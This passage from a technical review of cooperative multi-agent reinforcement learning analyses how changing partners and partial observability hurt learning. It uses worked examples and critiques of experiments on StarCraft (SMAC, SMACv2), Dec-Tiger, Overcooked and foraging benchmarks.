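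### Why stored experience goes stale

A replay buffer makes the averaging problem worse because it mixes old data with new. In the matching game, a buffer that holds equal numbers of early and recent steps gives the misleading values 0.55 and 0.45. Some early work on deep multi-agent learning therefore switched replay off or kept only recent data.

One of the two ways Foerster and colleagues tried to keep the buffer is importance sampling. It weights each stored step by the probability of the other agents' recorded actions under their current policies, divided by the probability under their policies at the time. In the matching game, an old step on which the partner played L gets the weight 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and one on which it played R gets 0.8/0.1, or 8. The early data alone then give the correct current values, 0.2 for L and 0.8 for R. But the estimate is noisy because it depends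 heavily on the few steps with weight 8. Foerster and colleagues capped the weights at 2 in their experiments. In this example, that cap would move both values to 0.5 and leave the learner unable to choose between them.

Their other method gives the Q-function a "fingerprint" of when the data were collected, consisting of the training iteration and the value of ε. The network can then learn different values for different stages of training instead of one average. This treats the partner's policy as hidden information.

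Foerster and colleagues tested both methods in StarCraft battles of three marines against three and five against five, with one agent per marine. Agents without a replay buffer did worst in every case, and an ordinary buffer helped despite its stale data. For networks without memory, importance sampling improved performance a little more and the fingerprint improved it a lot. Recurrent networks gained less, and in the smaller battle they gained nothing from either method, probably because a run of seemingly random moves already shows that an episode comes from early in training. They could predict ε fairly well from the recurrent network's memory.

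These results show that stale data did some harm, but losing the variety of old data did more. An experimenter therefore cannot measure the harm from staleness by removing the buffer.

*A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a modified replay buffer that stores all agents' experience together and samples the same time steps for every agent, so that the agents at least train on consistent records. PPO methods largely avoid the problem because they train on fresh batches and then discard them, but they need many more steps in the environment.

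### Frozen and scripted partners

The most direct way to remove non-stationarity is to give the learner a partner whose policy never changes. *Analysis of Independent Learning in Network Agents* (Tayeen, Biswal et al., 2022) compares this case with one where the partner also learns, using a simulated computer network with 11 routers. Each learning router chooses which neighbour to send data requests to, and its reward is lower when replies take longer or it has to repeat more requests. In the first experiment, only router N3 learned, and the other routers already used the best route. In the second, N3 learned at the same time as N9, one of the two neighbours it could choose. N3's reward was lower and fluctuated more when N9 was also learning.

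This is one of the few direct comparisons of fixed and learning partners, but it does not isolate the effect of learning, because N9 was an expert in the first experiment and started as a beginner that explored at random in the second. N3 might have done just as badly next to a fixed router that chose poor routes. To separate these effects, Tayeen and colleagues could have frozen N9 halfway through its training and let N3 learn beside that version. They report the result only as reward curves and do not quantify the loss.

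In the same network, they trained agents with and without a replay buffer. With the buffer, N3's reward was often steadier than without it but did not rise during training, which is consistent with the mixed results from StarCraft.

In *Behaviour-conditioned policies for cooperative reinforcement learning tasks*, Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2021) used frozen partners to avoid non-stationarity. Two agents had to collect items together on a grid. They first trained with copies of themselves. In a second phase, only the newest policy kept learning, with older saved versions as its partners. The trained agents consistently did better with more skilled partners, so a return measured with a frozen partner depends heavily on which version the experimenter freezes. Drawing partners from many versions also creates a new difficulty, because the learner has to work out which kind of partner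 it has in each episode.

### Training in turn and at different speeds

Agents can also take turns: one learns while the others hold still, and then the next one learns. Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2023), in *Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a small estimation problem. Three agents each receive a noisy measurement of the same number. Each multiplies its measurement by a weight K, and the team's estimate is the average of the three results. With the noise in their example, the best weight for agent 1 given the other two is

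K₁ = 2 − ⅔ (K₂ + K₃),

and the same holds for the others by symmetry. The best joint solution is K = 6/7, or about 0.86, for everyone.

Suppose all three agents start with a weight of 0 and adjust at the same time. The team's estimate is too small, so each raises its weight to 2. The estimate is then far too large, so each lowers its weight to −0.67, then raises it to 2.89, and the swings keep growing. If they take turns instead, agent 1 moves to 2, agent 2 to 0.67 and agent 3 to 0.22. In the next round they move to 1.41, 0.91 and 0.45, and all three weights continue towards 0.86.

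Simultaneous learning fails here only because each agent moves all the way to its best reply. If each moved only halfway, the weights would go from 0 to 1, then 0.83, then 0.86. The harm from non-stationarity therefore depends on the size of the agents' updates as well as on the task.

Nekoei and colleagues use this to build an adjustable version of the switch. One agent learns at a fast rate and the rest at a slow one, and the agents swap roles from time to time. Setting the slow rate equal to the fast one gives ordinary independent learning, and setting it to zero makes the agents take turns learning. Nekoei and colleagues test this method on 12 tasks from StarCraft, MPE, Level-Based Foraging and the Robotic Warehouse, with five seeds and returns rescaled to between 0 and 1.

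| Algorithm | Mean, one learning rate | Mean, two rates | Median, one learning rate | Median, two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 0.363 | 0.404 | 0.464 | 0.507 |
| IPPO | 0.534 | 0.599 | 0.578 | 0.714 |

Strict turn-taking beat ordinary IQL on some tasks, including a tag game and a foraging task with three agents, but it was usually worse than letting the other agents learn slowly. With three agents taking turns, each learns only a third of the time, so turn-taking reduces both non-stationarity and the amount of training per agent. The comparison therefore doesn't show that some non-stationarity is good for learning. A fair test of non-stationarity would give each agent the same number of updates in both versions and report how many environment steps this took.

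The gains in the table may also come partly from tuning. The two-rate version has three settings to tune and ordinary independent learning has one, so tuning it gave more chances of a good result by luck. When both versions of Q-learning got 50 tuning trials, the two-rate version won on 7 of 10 tasks. If the two were equally good, the two-rate version would still win on at least 7 about 17 per cent of the time.

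With partners that learned more slowly, IQL's return clearly improved on one of the three warehouse tasks but stayed close to zero on the other two. Partners that learn too fast are therefore unlikely to fully explain IQL's failure in the warehouse, and the rarity of rewards remains a plausible explanation.

Lin and colleagues update agents in turn, with each agent's policy written as a readable computer program. A language model uses scores and error reports to rewrite one agent's program while the other's stays fixed. The model can read the other agent's program, so it doesn't have to infer that agent's policy from past behaviour.

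### Changing the partner after training

Swapping in a new partner at test time measures how quickly a trained agent adapts. A poor result does not show that learning alongside changing partners was hard, because the swap happens after training and the new partner may behave consistently throughout.

*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test in Overcooked. The agent is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and its input includes a record of the last five episodes. It learned from examples of good responses to many kinds of partner. Its weights stay fixed at test time, so it can adapt only through this record. In the swap test, the agent played a few episodes with one partner and then switched to another with different habits. "Active" partners avoid staying on the same tile, "still" partners prefer to stay, and "dish-averse" partners avoid picking up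 dishes. The table shows how many episodes the agent took to reach its usual return with the new partner.

| Old partner | New partner active | New partner still | New partner dish-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | – | 6 | 6 |
| Still | 5 | – | 2 |
| Dish-averse | 2 | 1 | – |

Recovery took 3.67 episodes on average. The slowest recoveries took five or six, about as long as the old partner takes to disappear from a five-episode record. Stale data may therefore be slowing this agent too, even though it has no replay buffer and is no longer learning. In a separate test, it also coordinated worse with longer records, which Wang and colleagues attribute to outdated information.

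Ordinary fine-tuning is much slower. Wang and colleagues let one comparison agent keep training for 50 episodes with each new partner, and its average return across five kitchen layouts rose only from 56.16 to 56.33. Their own agent averaged 68.79. The swap test covers only six swaps in one layout, and recovery time doesn't measure how much reward the team lost while recovering.

### Partner noise and the collapse of cooperation

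In some games a partner's mistakes can make cooperation a bad choice. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) analyses this with the Stag Hunt, in which two agents each choose to hunt stag or hare. An agent's payoff is 5 if both hunt stag, −5 if it hunts stag alone, and 2 whenever it hunts hare. If the partner hunts stag with probability q, the average payoff from hunting stag is 5q − 5(1 − q) = 10q − 5, which exceeds 2 only when q is above 0.7.

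A partner that has settled on stag but explores at rate ε hunts stag with probability 1 − ε/2, so hare is the better reply early in training, while ε is above 0.6. Near this threshold, the learner also has trouble telling which action is better. When the partner hunts stag with probability q = 0.75, stag is worth only 0.5 more than hare on average, but its payoff in each hunt is either 5 or −5. It takes about 300 hunts before the difference is twice its standard error. A few unlucky hunts can push the learner towards hare, which gives the partner a reason to switch too.

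Ganguly and colleagues go further and argue that cooperation near the threshold decays exponentially and then collapses permanently. Their formula does not quite support this. In it, the probability of hunting stag falls towards 0.7 but never crosses it, so chance would have to take the probability below 0.7 for cooperation to collapse. They also propose an algorithm that learns less from stag hunts when the partner is unpredictable.

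The experiments do not settle the question, because their scripted partner played randomly and did not learn. With this partner, ordinary PPO hunted stag about 63 per cent of the time, and the modified algorithm did so more than 92 per cent of the time in tests with added noise. But if the script plays stag and hare equally often, hare is the better reply under the payoffs above, so a high rate of stag is not clearly a success. In another test, ordinary agents kept cooperating more than 90 per cent of the time with 40 per cent partner noise, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that collapse is inevitable. A direct test would compare a learning partner with a fixed partner that makes mistakes equally often.

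### What theory proves

The simplest results concern a single learner that chooses repeatedly among a few actions. If each action's rewards come from a fixed distribution, the regret of the UCB1 algorithm, which is its shortfall from always choosing the best action, grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. In a harder version, an adversary sets all the rewards in advance, and they may change from round to round. Algorithms can still guarantee low regret, but only relative to the best single action over the whole period.

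A no-regret guarantee can be weak. Suppose the partner in the matching game plays L 90 per cent of the time for 1,000 rounds and then 20 per cent of the time for another 1,000. Always playing L earns about 1,100 and always playing R earns about 900, so a learner that never leaves L has no regret, even though switching to R at the right moment would earn about 1,700. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues also note that the usual definition of regret is inadequate if the partner reacts to the learner, because the partner would have behaved differently against another sequence of actions.

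For teams, Nekoei and colleagues prove that taking turns converges if each agent finds its exact best reply. No turn can lower the team's return, and the return has an upper limit, so it must settle. But it may settle where no single agent can improve the return alone, even if two agents could improve it by changing together. In the penalty game from the previous section, for example, taking turns will never move two agents away from both playing the safe middle action, which earns them 50 instead of 250.

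Some guarantees also hold when agents learn at the same time. Yongacoglu and Arslan (2023) give conditions under which independent Q-learners reach an equilibrium with high probability without synchronising their policy changes. Their proof depends on constant learning rates. For teams whose members all see the full state, other methods guarantee the best joint policy by changing policies much more slowly than value estimates. These results don't cover the usual experiment, in which neural networks learn from partial views and all policies change at once.

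### What a frozen partner takes away

The main objection to frozen partners is that they remove part of the coordination problem along with the non-stationarity. When both agents in the matching game are learning, matching on L and matching on R are equally good, and the agents have to settle on one. Once the experimenter freezes the partner on L, the learner only has to find the best reply.

In the penalty game, freezing one agent can seem to have a huge effect or none at all, depending on which action it is frozen on. With k = −25, nine algorithms reached only 50 out of 250 when both agents learned. If the experimenter freezes agent A on action 1, agent B only has to discover that action 3 gives a reward of 10, and the team can easily reach 250. The whole gain of 200 can't be attributed to removing non-stationarity, because the agents also no longer have to agree on a plan. If the experimenter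 freezes A on the middle action instead, B can do no better than 50.

Freezing can also change the best possible return. Two learners in the matching game could earn 1 per step, but a learner whose frozen partner plays L 90 per cent of the time can earn at most 0.9. Suppose the two learners reach 0.93 and the learner with the frozen partner reaches 0.89. Freezing then reduces the learning gap from 0.07 to 0.01, even though the lower raw return makes the task look harder.

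Taking turns partly answers the objection, because every agent still learns and no one has fixed the joint plan in advance. The objection is also weaker when only one joint plan is best, as in the estimation problem with three agents, where simultaneous best replies still diverge. But even this is partly a coordination failure, since all three agents correct the same error at once.

Replaying a partner's saved policies would allow a cleaner test. The experimenter trains two agents together and saves the partner's policy at regular intervals. One new learner then trains only with the partner's final policy. Another trains with the saved policies in their original order, followed by a long period with the final one. Both learners end up with the same partner, so they have the same best response and the same highest possible final return, and any difference in how fast or how well they learn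 comes from the partner's earlier changes. A third learner, paired with a partner that is still learning, would show how much more changes when the partner can respond and the two have to settle on a plan together.

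## Partial observability and the loss from hidden information

To measure the loss from partial observability, an experimenter changes what the agents observe and keeps the rules and partners the same. Freezing a partner does not measure this loss, because it does not change what the learning agent can see. The effect on the return depends mostly on whether any agent needs the hidden information and which agents have it, and much less on how much is hidden.

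### Three versions of a coin game

A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability. Agent 2 has to name the side, and the team earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

If neither agent sees the coin, the team earns 0.5 on average whatever it does. No policy can obtain the hidden information, so the whole loss of 0.5 is a drop in the best achievable return. If agent 2 sees the coin, the best achievable return is 1. The task is still partially observable because agent 1 does not see the coin, but agent 1 does not need to.

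Now suppose that only agent 1 sees the coin, but it can raise a flag that agent 2 sees. The best return is again 1, but the agents must settle on a code, such as a raised flag for heads. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) calls this meaningful partial observability, which means that one agent sees something that matters to another agent's present or future choices, and the other agent can neither see it nor infer it from its own observations. The paper argues that a task without this property is not truly decentralised, because each agent can ignore the missing information or infer it without help.

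The flag version is harder to learn than the version in which agent 2 sees the coin, although the best return is the same. Let h and t be the probabilities that agent 1 raises the flag after heads and after tails. Let u and d be the probabilities that agent 2 answers "heads" when the flag is up and when it is down. The average return is

½ + ½ (h − t)(u − d).

Untrained agents act almost at random, so both brackets start close to zero. When agent 2 ignores the flag, u − d is zero and agent 1's actions don't affect the return. When agent 1 raises the flag regardless of the coin, h − t is zero and agent 2 gains nothing by reading the flag. Each agent can therefore learn its half of the code only after the other has partly learned its own.

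The definition does not require that agents have any way to signal. If the experimenter removes the flag, agent 1 still knows what agent 2 needs, but the best return any algorithm can achieve drops to 0.5. A variant meant to test whether agents learn to share information must therefore give them a way to do so, even if it is only seeing one another move.

Hidden information can also be relevant and obtainable when all agents know the same things. *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Pritz and Leung, 2025) uses a grid world with treasures in three corners, only one of which gives a reward. Visiting the fourth corner reveals which one for a single timestep. All agents receive the same observation, so they have to find and remember the information but don't need to communicate it.

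### Missing information and divided information

In larger tasks, some information is missing from the whole team and some is divided among its members. Dec-Tiger, a classic test problem, shows that these can cause separate losses. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (Phan, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) describes it as follows. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and at each step each of two agents either listens or opens a door. Listening reduces the team's reward by 1 per agent and indicates the correct side 85 per cent of the time. If both agents open the same door, the team gets 20 if it is the safe one and −50 if it is the tiger's. If they open different doors, the team gets −100. If one agent opens a door while the other listens, the team gets 9 for the safe door and −101 for the tiger's. Opening any door ends the episode.

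With two steps, the best returns are:

| What each agent knows | Best plan | Best return |
|---|---|---|
| The tiger's position | Both open the safe door at once | 20 |
| What both agents heard | Listen, then open a door only if both heard the same side | 10.8 |
| Only what it heard itself | Listen twice | −4 |

The middle figure includes a loss of 2 for the first round of listening. Both agents hear the correct side with probability 0.7225 and the wrong side with probability 0.0225, so opening a door when they agree adds 0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50, or about 13.3. They disagree 25.5 per cent of the time and then listen again, which subtracts another 0.5 on average.

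Agents that cannot share what they heard do best by never opening a door, because the penalties are so large when they open different doors or when one agent opens a door alone. Imperfect hearing lowers the best return by 9.2, and dividing the information between the agents lowers it by another 14.8. Showing every agent the tiger's position removes both losses, while letting the agents share what they heard removes only the second.

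Hidden information can also enlarge the learning gap. Phan and colleagues trained agents on a four-step version, for which they report a best possible return of 4.8. Algorithms that used the tiger's true position during training, as QMIX does, averaged about −15, which is what two agents earn by opening the same door without listening. A value function given the tiger's position values opening the other door at 20, even though the agents cannot tell which door that is. AERIAL, the algorithm they propose, replaces the true state with a learned summary of all the agents' memories, and it averaged about zero.

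### Worst-case complexity

Complexity theory shows a similar difference between missing information and information divided among agents. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved that Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete with as few as two agents, even if the agents' observations together reveal the full state. Pynadath and Tambe (2002) then varied what the agents observe and whether they can communicate without penalty.

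| What the agents observe | No communication | Free communication |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the full state | P-complete | P-complete |
| Together they see the full state, but each sees only part | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Even together they see only part of the state | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Computers can solve problems in P in time that grows only polynomially with problem size. PSPACE limits memory to polynomial growth but does not limit time, and it is also the class for a single agent with hidden state. Free communication reduces the complexity so much because a team that shares all its observations can act as a single agent. NEXP is much larger than P, and no algorithm can solve every NEXP-complete problem in polynomial time.

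The difficulty also depends on whether the agents affect one another. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004) showed that the problem is NP-complete if the agents together see the full state and each agent's actions affect only its own part of the state and its own observations. In that case, only the shared reward links the agents.

These are worst-case results, so they do not show that a particular benchmark is hard. The same family of problems includes very easy ones, such as the coin game in which agent 2 sees the coin. Researchers have to test a benchmark to learn whether hidden information makes it difficult.

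### StarCraft battles without observations

The best-studied case is SMAC, which Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) presented in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* as a test of cooperation under partial observability. Each agent sees units within a radius of 9, including their position, health and type, and can shoot at enemies within a radius of 6. An agent cannot distinguish a teammate that is out of sight from a dead one. However, each map always starts with the same units in the same places, and the enemy follows a script.

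Agents need no observations to play a fully deterministic game perfectly. In such a game, every episode starts in the same state and each joint action leads to exactly one next state. Some best joint policy involves no random choices, so every episode under it runs the same way. Each agent could therefore replay a fixed list of its actions without observing anything, and the return would be the same. A policy that depends only on the timestep and the agent's identity is called an open-loop policy.

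Hiding the whole map therefore cannot lower the best achievable return in a deterministic game. It may still slow learning, because an exploring agent departs from its planned course and needs observations to tell where it is.

Ellis and colleagues tested how close SMAC comes to this case. They trained MAPPO with the usual observations plus the timestep, and again with only the timestep and the agent's identity. They also trained QMIX without observations on the maps that MAPPO could not completely solve with only those two inputs. The training signal still used the full state. Map names list the units on each side, so 27m_vs_30m is 27 marines against 30.

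| Result without observations | Maps |
|---|---|
| MAPPO did as well as with observations | 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane |
| MAPPO won often, but clearly less than with observations | 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m |
| MAPPO learned nothing, but QMIX did well | 2c_vs_64zg |
| Neither learned a good policy | 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, corridor, 3s5z_vs_3s6z |

The successes are stronger evidence than the failures, because an open-loop policy that wins nearly every battle proves that the map can be won without the missing observations. A failure may only mean that the algorithm did not find the right sequence of actions, as happened with MAPPO on 2c_vs_64zg.

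The open-loop policies still received some information about the battle, because they kept SMAC's mask of available actions, which blocks attacks on enemies out of range. Suppose a policy gives nearly all its weight to attacking and a little to moving forward at every timestep. With the mask, the agent advances until an enemy comes into range and then shoots, so it reacts to the battle without observing it. The results therefore show that the timestep and the mask are enough to win on many maps, but they do not fully support Ellis and colleagues' conclusion that these maps have little randomness.

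### Predicting values from the timestep

Ellis and colleagues also examined how much QMIX's value estimates depend on what happens in the battle. They recorded the value that each trained team's network assigned to its situation at every step. They then trained a new network to predict these values with some or all of the features set to zero, using 8,192 episodes for training and 4,096 others for testing.

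With every feature set to zero, the network could use only the timestep, yet its error was mostly between 5 and 10 per cent of the average value and peaked at about 15 per cent. Hiding every feature raised the error by at most 7 percentage points on any SMAC map, while the error with every feature visible was up to 14 per cent. Of the features hidden separately, the enemies' health mattered most.

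Low errors like these show that battles under a trained team follow a predictable course, but not that agents can choose good actions without observations. If one action is worth 10 and another 10.3, an error of 5 per cent is larger than the difference between them. A network could therefore predict how well a battle is going and still fail to pick the right target. The open-loop experiments are more direct evidence because they measure battles won.

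### Random battles in SMACv2

To make observations necessary, Ellis and colleagues made three changes, and the result is SMACv2:

- The game draws each team's units at random from three types. Both sides get the same types, apart from any extra enemies.
- Units start in random positions. Either the two sides mirror each other across the map, or the enemies surround the agents from four directions.
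- Each type of unit has its true sight and attack ranges from StarCraft, with a minimum attack range of 2, instead of one fixed value for all.

An agent no longer knows in advance what kind of unit it controls or where the enemy is, so no fixed list of actions works in every episode. The open-loop version of MAPPO failed to learn a good policy on any SMACv2 map, although ordinary MAPPO and QMIX often won on some of them. In the prediction test, hiding all features raised the error by at least 12 percentage points on every five-unit SMACv2 map, compared with at most 7 on SMAC.

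SMACv2 thus requires agents to use their own observations, but not necessarily those of their teammates. In SMAC, an agent sees further than it can shoot and the two armies start close together, so the agent can approach and attack whatever it sees. Random starts do not remove this shortcut. In the SMACv2 experiments, IPPO and MAPPO performed almost identically, so giving the critic the full state during training brought little benefit.

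SMACv2 is also not a controlled variant of SMAC, because it makes all three changes at once. Ellis and colleagues conclude from further tests that the random unit types and random positions together explain the difficulty.

### Making enemies visible to only some agents

The extended partial observability challenge adds a setting, p, that controls how many agents can see each enemy. It works in these steps:

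1. The first agent to have an enemy within its sight range can see that enemy normally for the rest of the episode. If several agents spot it at the same timestep, the game picks one at random.
2. At that moment, the game makes a random draw for each of the other agents, which succeeds with probability p.
3. An agent whose draw succeeds can see the enemy whenever it is in range.
4. An agent whose draw fails receives no information about that enemy for the rest of the episode, even at close range.

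Hiding an enemy from some agents makes it difficult for the team to focus fire, that is, to attack one enemy together until it dies. With six agents, all six can see an enemy in range when p = 1, and only one can when p = 0. When p = 0.5, an average of 3.5 agents can see it, but all six see it only about 3 per cent of the time.

Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX and MAPPO with six agents against five enemies. The agents came close to solving the task in several cases at p = 1, but struggled to reach even modest win rates at p = 0. Results at p = 0.5 were similar to those at p = 0. The difference between p = 1 and p = 0 was generally smaller for QMIX than for MAPPO. Ellis and colleagues suggest that an extra 50 per cent chance of seeing an enemy is too little for the group to agree on targets.

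At first, though, p made little difference. A clear effect appeared only after Ellis and colleagues changed two other things. They removed the mask of available actions, so an agent that chooses an impossible attack now does nothing. With the mask, a policy could give every attack a high weight without observing the targets, because the environment ruled out the impossible ones. The researchers also added a sixth agent to the five-against-five battle. They believe that agents in the original, harder battle were still struggling with more basic problems, so choosing targets together hardly mattered.

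An experimenter who tested only the original version might have concluded that hidden information does not matter in StarCraft. These changes apply at every value of p, so the comparison between values is still fair. But the size of the effect applies to the modified task, not to SMACv2 in general.

It is also unclear whether p changes only what the agents see. Ellis and colleagues describe p = 0 as the case in which only the first agent to see an enemy can target it. If that is literally true, lowering p removes useful actions as well as information, and even a team with perfect communication could not always focus its fire. The drop in win rate would then overstate the loss from hidden information. Either way, nobody knows the best possible win rate at p = 0, so the results do not show how much of the drop a better algorithm could recover.

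### Separate settings for noise and random starts

MessySMAC, which Phan and colleagues introduced alongside AERIAL, keeps the original SMAC maps and adds two adjustable settings. The first, φ, is the probability that the measured values in an agent's observation switch sign, so that an enemy on the left appears to be on the right. The second, K, is the number of random actions the agents take before the episode starts. With both set to 0, the game is ordinary SMAC. An experimenter can therefore add noise and random starts separately on the same map, which SMACv2 does not allow.

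Phan and colleagues varied each setting while holding the other at its default (φ = 15 per cent or K = 10). They tested AERIAL, a simpler version of it, QMIX and QPLEX (a relative of QMIX) on six maps, with 20 runs per configuration. The average win rate of all four algorithms fell as either setting rose, and AERIAL did best throughout. MAPPO did especially badly with both settings at their defaults. It had won between 60 and 90 per cent of battles on five of the six original maps, but it made notable progress on only one map in MessySMAC.

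Both settings probably don't work as intended. The enemy may already be attacking while the agents take their random actions, so a larger K can leave the agents with a weakened team as well as an unfamiliar starting position. A fairer comparison would start the enemy's attack only after the random steps.

The noise may remove less information than it seems to. Health and distance are never negative in SMAC, so a negative value for either shows that its sign has been switched. If all the values in an observation switch together, an agent can recover the original by switching them back. The best return would then stay the same, and the entire loss would come from a wider learning gap. If each value switches independently, the agent can still correct the health values but not the directions, so some information is lost.

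### When seeing more makes little difference

*AgentMixer* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared MAPPO on SMACv2 with a version whose policies also received the full state during evaluation. The two performed about equally well, so the paper concludes that global information is not important for learning in SMACv2.

The result supports only the narrower conclusion that MAPPO gained little from the extra information. Extra information cannot lower the best possible return, so an algorithm that earns the same return with and without it has at least as large a learning gap with the full state. Suppose the best possible win rates are 0.9 with the full state and 0.7 without it, and MAPPO wins half its battles either way. The full state raises an ideal team's win rate by 0.2, but MAPPO's learning gap grows from 0.2 to 0.4, perhaps because of the extra inputs, which cancels the benefit.

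Other results in the same paper show how large the learning gap is. AgentMixer, the algorithm Li, Zhao and colleagues propose, trains a joint policy on the full state together with individual policies that need only local observations. MAT-Dec, a transformer-based method, lets each agent see every agent's observations, even during evaluation. The table shows median win rates.

| SMACv2 map | MAPPO, own observations | MAT-Dec, everyone's observations | AgentMixer, own observations |
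|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Terran, 5 against 5 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Protoss, 10 against 10 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Terran, 10 against 10 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Zerg, 10 against 10 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Mean | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

AgentMixer's results show that agents can win about 59 per cent of these battles using only their own observations. At least 0.17 of MAPPO's average shortfall therefore comes from imperfect learning rather than hidden information. Because MAPPO's learning has so much room to improve, a test with it is unlikely to show how much performance is lost when information is hidden.

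Li, Zhao and colleagues report a much larger effect in Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where each agent controls part of a simulated body. They gave each agent information only about its own part, and they call partial observability a critical challenge there. In one comparison, a policy with the full state did very well in training, but agents trained to imitate it from partial observations did badly.

That drop may also overstate the loss from hidden information, because the full-state policy can be a poor policy to imitate. In their example, two agents must cross through either of two passages, and each passage fits two small agents or one large one. Each agent knows only its own size. The full-state policy sends both agents through the shorter passage when both are small. An agent that imitates this cannot tell when its partner is large, so the two sometimes collide. They would do better to follow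 a fixed rule of taking different passages, but they don't learn that rule by imitating the full-state policy.

A small effect is more informative when the return is already close to its maximum. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) trained two agents to collect two food items on an 8 × 8 grid in Level-Based Foraging, with either full or restricted sight. The highest possible return is 1. Throughput is the number of items collected per timestep.

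| Algorithm | Return, full sight | Return, restricted sight | Throughput, full sight | Throughput, restricted sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 0.984 | 0.981 | 0.167 | 0.120 |
| IQL | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.194 | 0.146 |
| IPPO | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.139 | 0.122 |
| QMIX | 0.442 | 0.593 | 0.036 | 0.075 |

IQL reached 0.990 with restricted sight, so the best possible return there is at least about 0.99, and hiding information can have lowered it by at most about 0.01. A better algorithm could easily overturn the SMACv2 result, but not this one.

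But the return reflects only part of the loss from hidden information. Throughput fell by 28 per cent for MAPPO and 25 per cent for IQL, so MAPPO needed roughly 16 steps instead of 12 to collect the food, and IQL roughly 14 instead of 10. An episode allows 50 steps, which gave the agents plenty of time to search for what they could not see. The same restriction would probably have clearly lowered the return if episodes had been limited to 12 steps or each step had carried a penalty.

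The apparent gains for IPPO and QMIX are less certain. IPPO's return with full sight has a 95 per cent confidence interval of ± 0.231, so a single bad run may account for much of the difference. QMIX's intervals overlap.

With three agents and three food items on a 10 × 10 grid, restricted sight lowered MAPPO's return from 0.984 to 0.872 and IPPO's from 0.992 to 0.785. Papoudakis and colleagues also found drops for both algorithms. But IQL's return rose from 0.303 to 0.625 in the tests by Cardei and colleagues. Like MADDPG's in the earlier experiments, IQL's learning gap must have shrunk, in this case by at least 0.32. But the training budget also varied between the foraging settings, so some of the gain may have come from longer training.

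## Testing whether trained agents use memory and teammates' information

A designer can hide information from agents without changing what they have to do, as on the StarCraft maps that policies could win without observations. Researchers therefore need to check that a change to a task had the intended effect. They can compare the returns of agents with more or less information or memory, or measure how much a trained agent's actions depend on its past and on its teammates.

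### Memory improvability

Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, call a task memory-improvable if agents with more information about the state earn more than agents with less, when all other factors are roughly equal. They work with single agents, and their main illustration is the game Battleship, in which an agent fires at squares on a grid to hit hidden ships. They describe three versions:

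- The agent learns only whether its last shot hit.
- The agent sees a chart of all its earlier hits and misses.
- The agent sees the chart and the positions of the ships.

The return of a memoryless agent in the first version is the lowest to expect. The second version shows how much memory can add, because an agent with perfect memory could draw the chart for itself. The third gives an upper limit that an agent usually cannot reach through memory, because past shots do not reveal where the remaining ships are.

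The definition allows a comparison with either of the better-informed versions, but comparing with the full state can wrongly label a game memory-improvable. In the coin game where neither agent sees the coin, showing it to them raises the best return from 0.5 to 1, but no amount of memory would help. For Battleship, Tao and colleagues avoid this problem by using the average result of an optimal strategy based only on its own shots. They also trained three algorithms with memory on their tasks, and all three did better than the memoryless agent, which is more direct evidence that memory helps.

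Their experiments also show that other factors can easily distort such comparisons. In one popular group of tests, an agent moves a simulated body while the experimenter hides either the positions or the velocities of its joints. More often than not, a recurrent agent missing this information beat a memoryless agent that saw everything. Memory could at best recover what was hidden, so the recurrent network must have helped in some other way. In another task, where a rover inspects rocks, Tao and colleagues gave even the perfect-memory agent a recurrent network because it learned better with one.

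Training settings had large effects too. In a maze task, results generally improved when 256 environments ran in parallel instead of 64, for the same total number of steps. Wider networks improved results on one of the walking tasks. An earlier benchmark had suggested that memory does not help in Battleship, and Tao and colleagues attribute their different result to differences in hyperparameters and testing methods.

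### The memory gap in team tasks

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, ran the largest check of this kind for teams, covering 37 scenarios from MPE, Hanabi, two versions of Overcooked, the StarCraft-style simulator SMAX, and MaBrax, in which several agents control one simulated body. They trained IPPO and MAPPO, each with reactive and recurrent policies, using ten seeds and tuning hyperparameters for each scenario. Every agent had its own network, so parameter sharing cannot explain the results.

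Their memory gap is the difference

Δ = J(recurrent) − J(reactive)

between two runs with the same scenario, algorithm and seed. They applied a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. Memory counts as beneficial if the test is significant at the 5 per cent level and a separate measure also finds that the recurrent policy uses its history.

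A recurrent policy can always ignore its memory, so memory cannot lower the best possible return. Unless it is due to chance, a negative gap therefore means that the recurrent agents learned less well. A gap near zero could mean either that memory is useless in that task or that the agents failed to learn to use it.

### Measuring dependence in bits

The other measures, which Tessera and colleagues call probes, rely on mutual information. This is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

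I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

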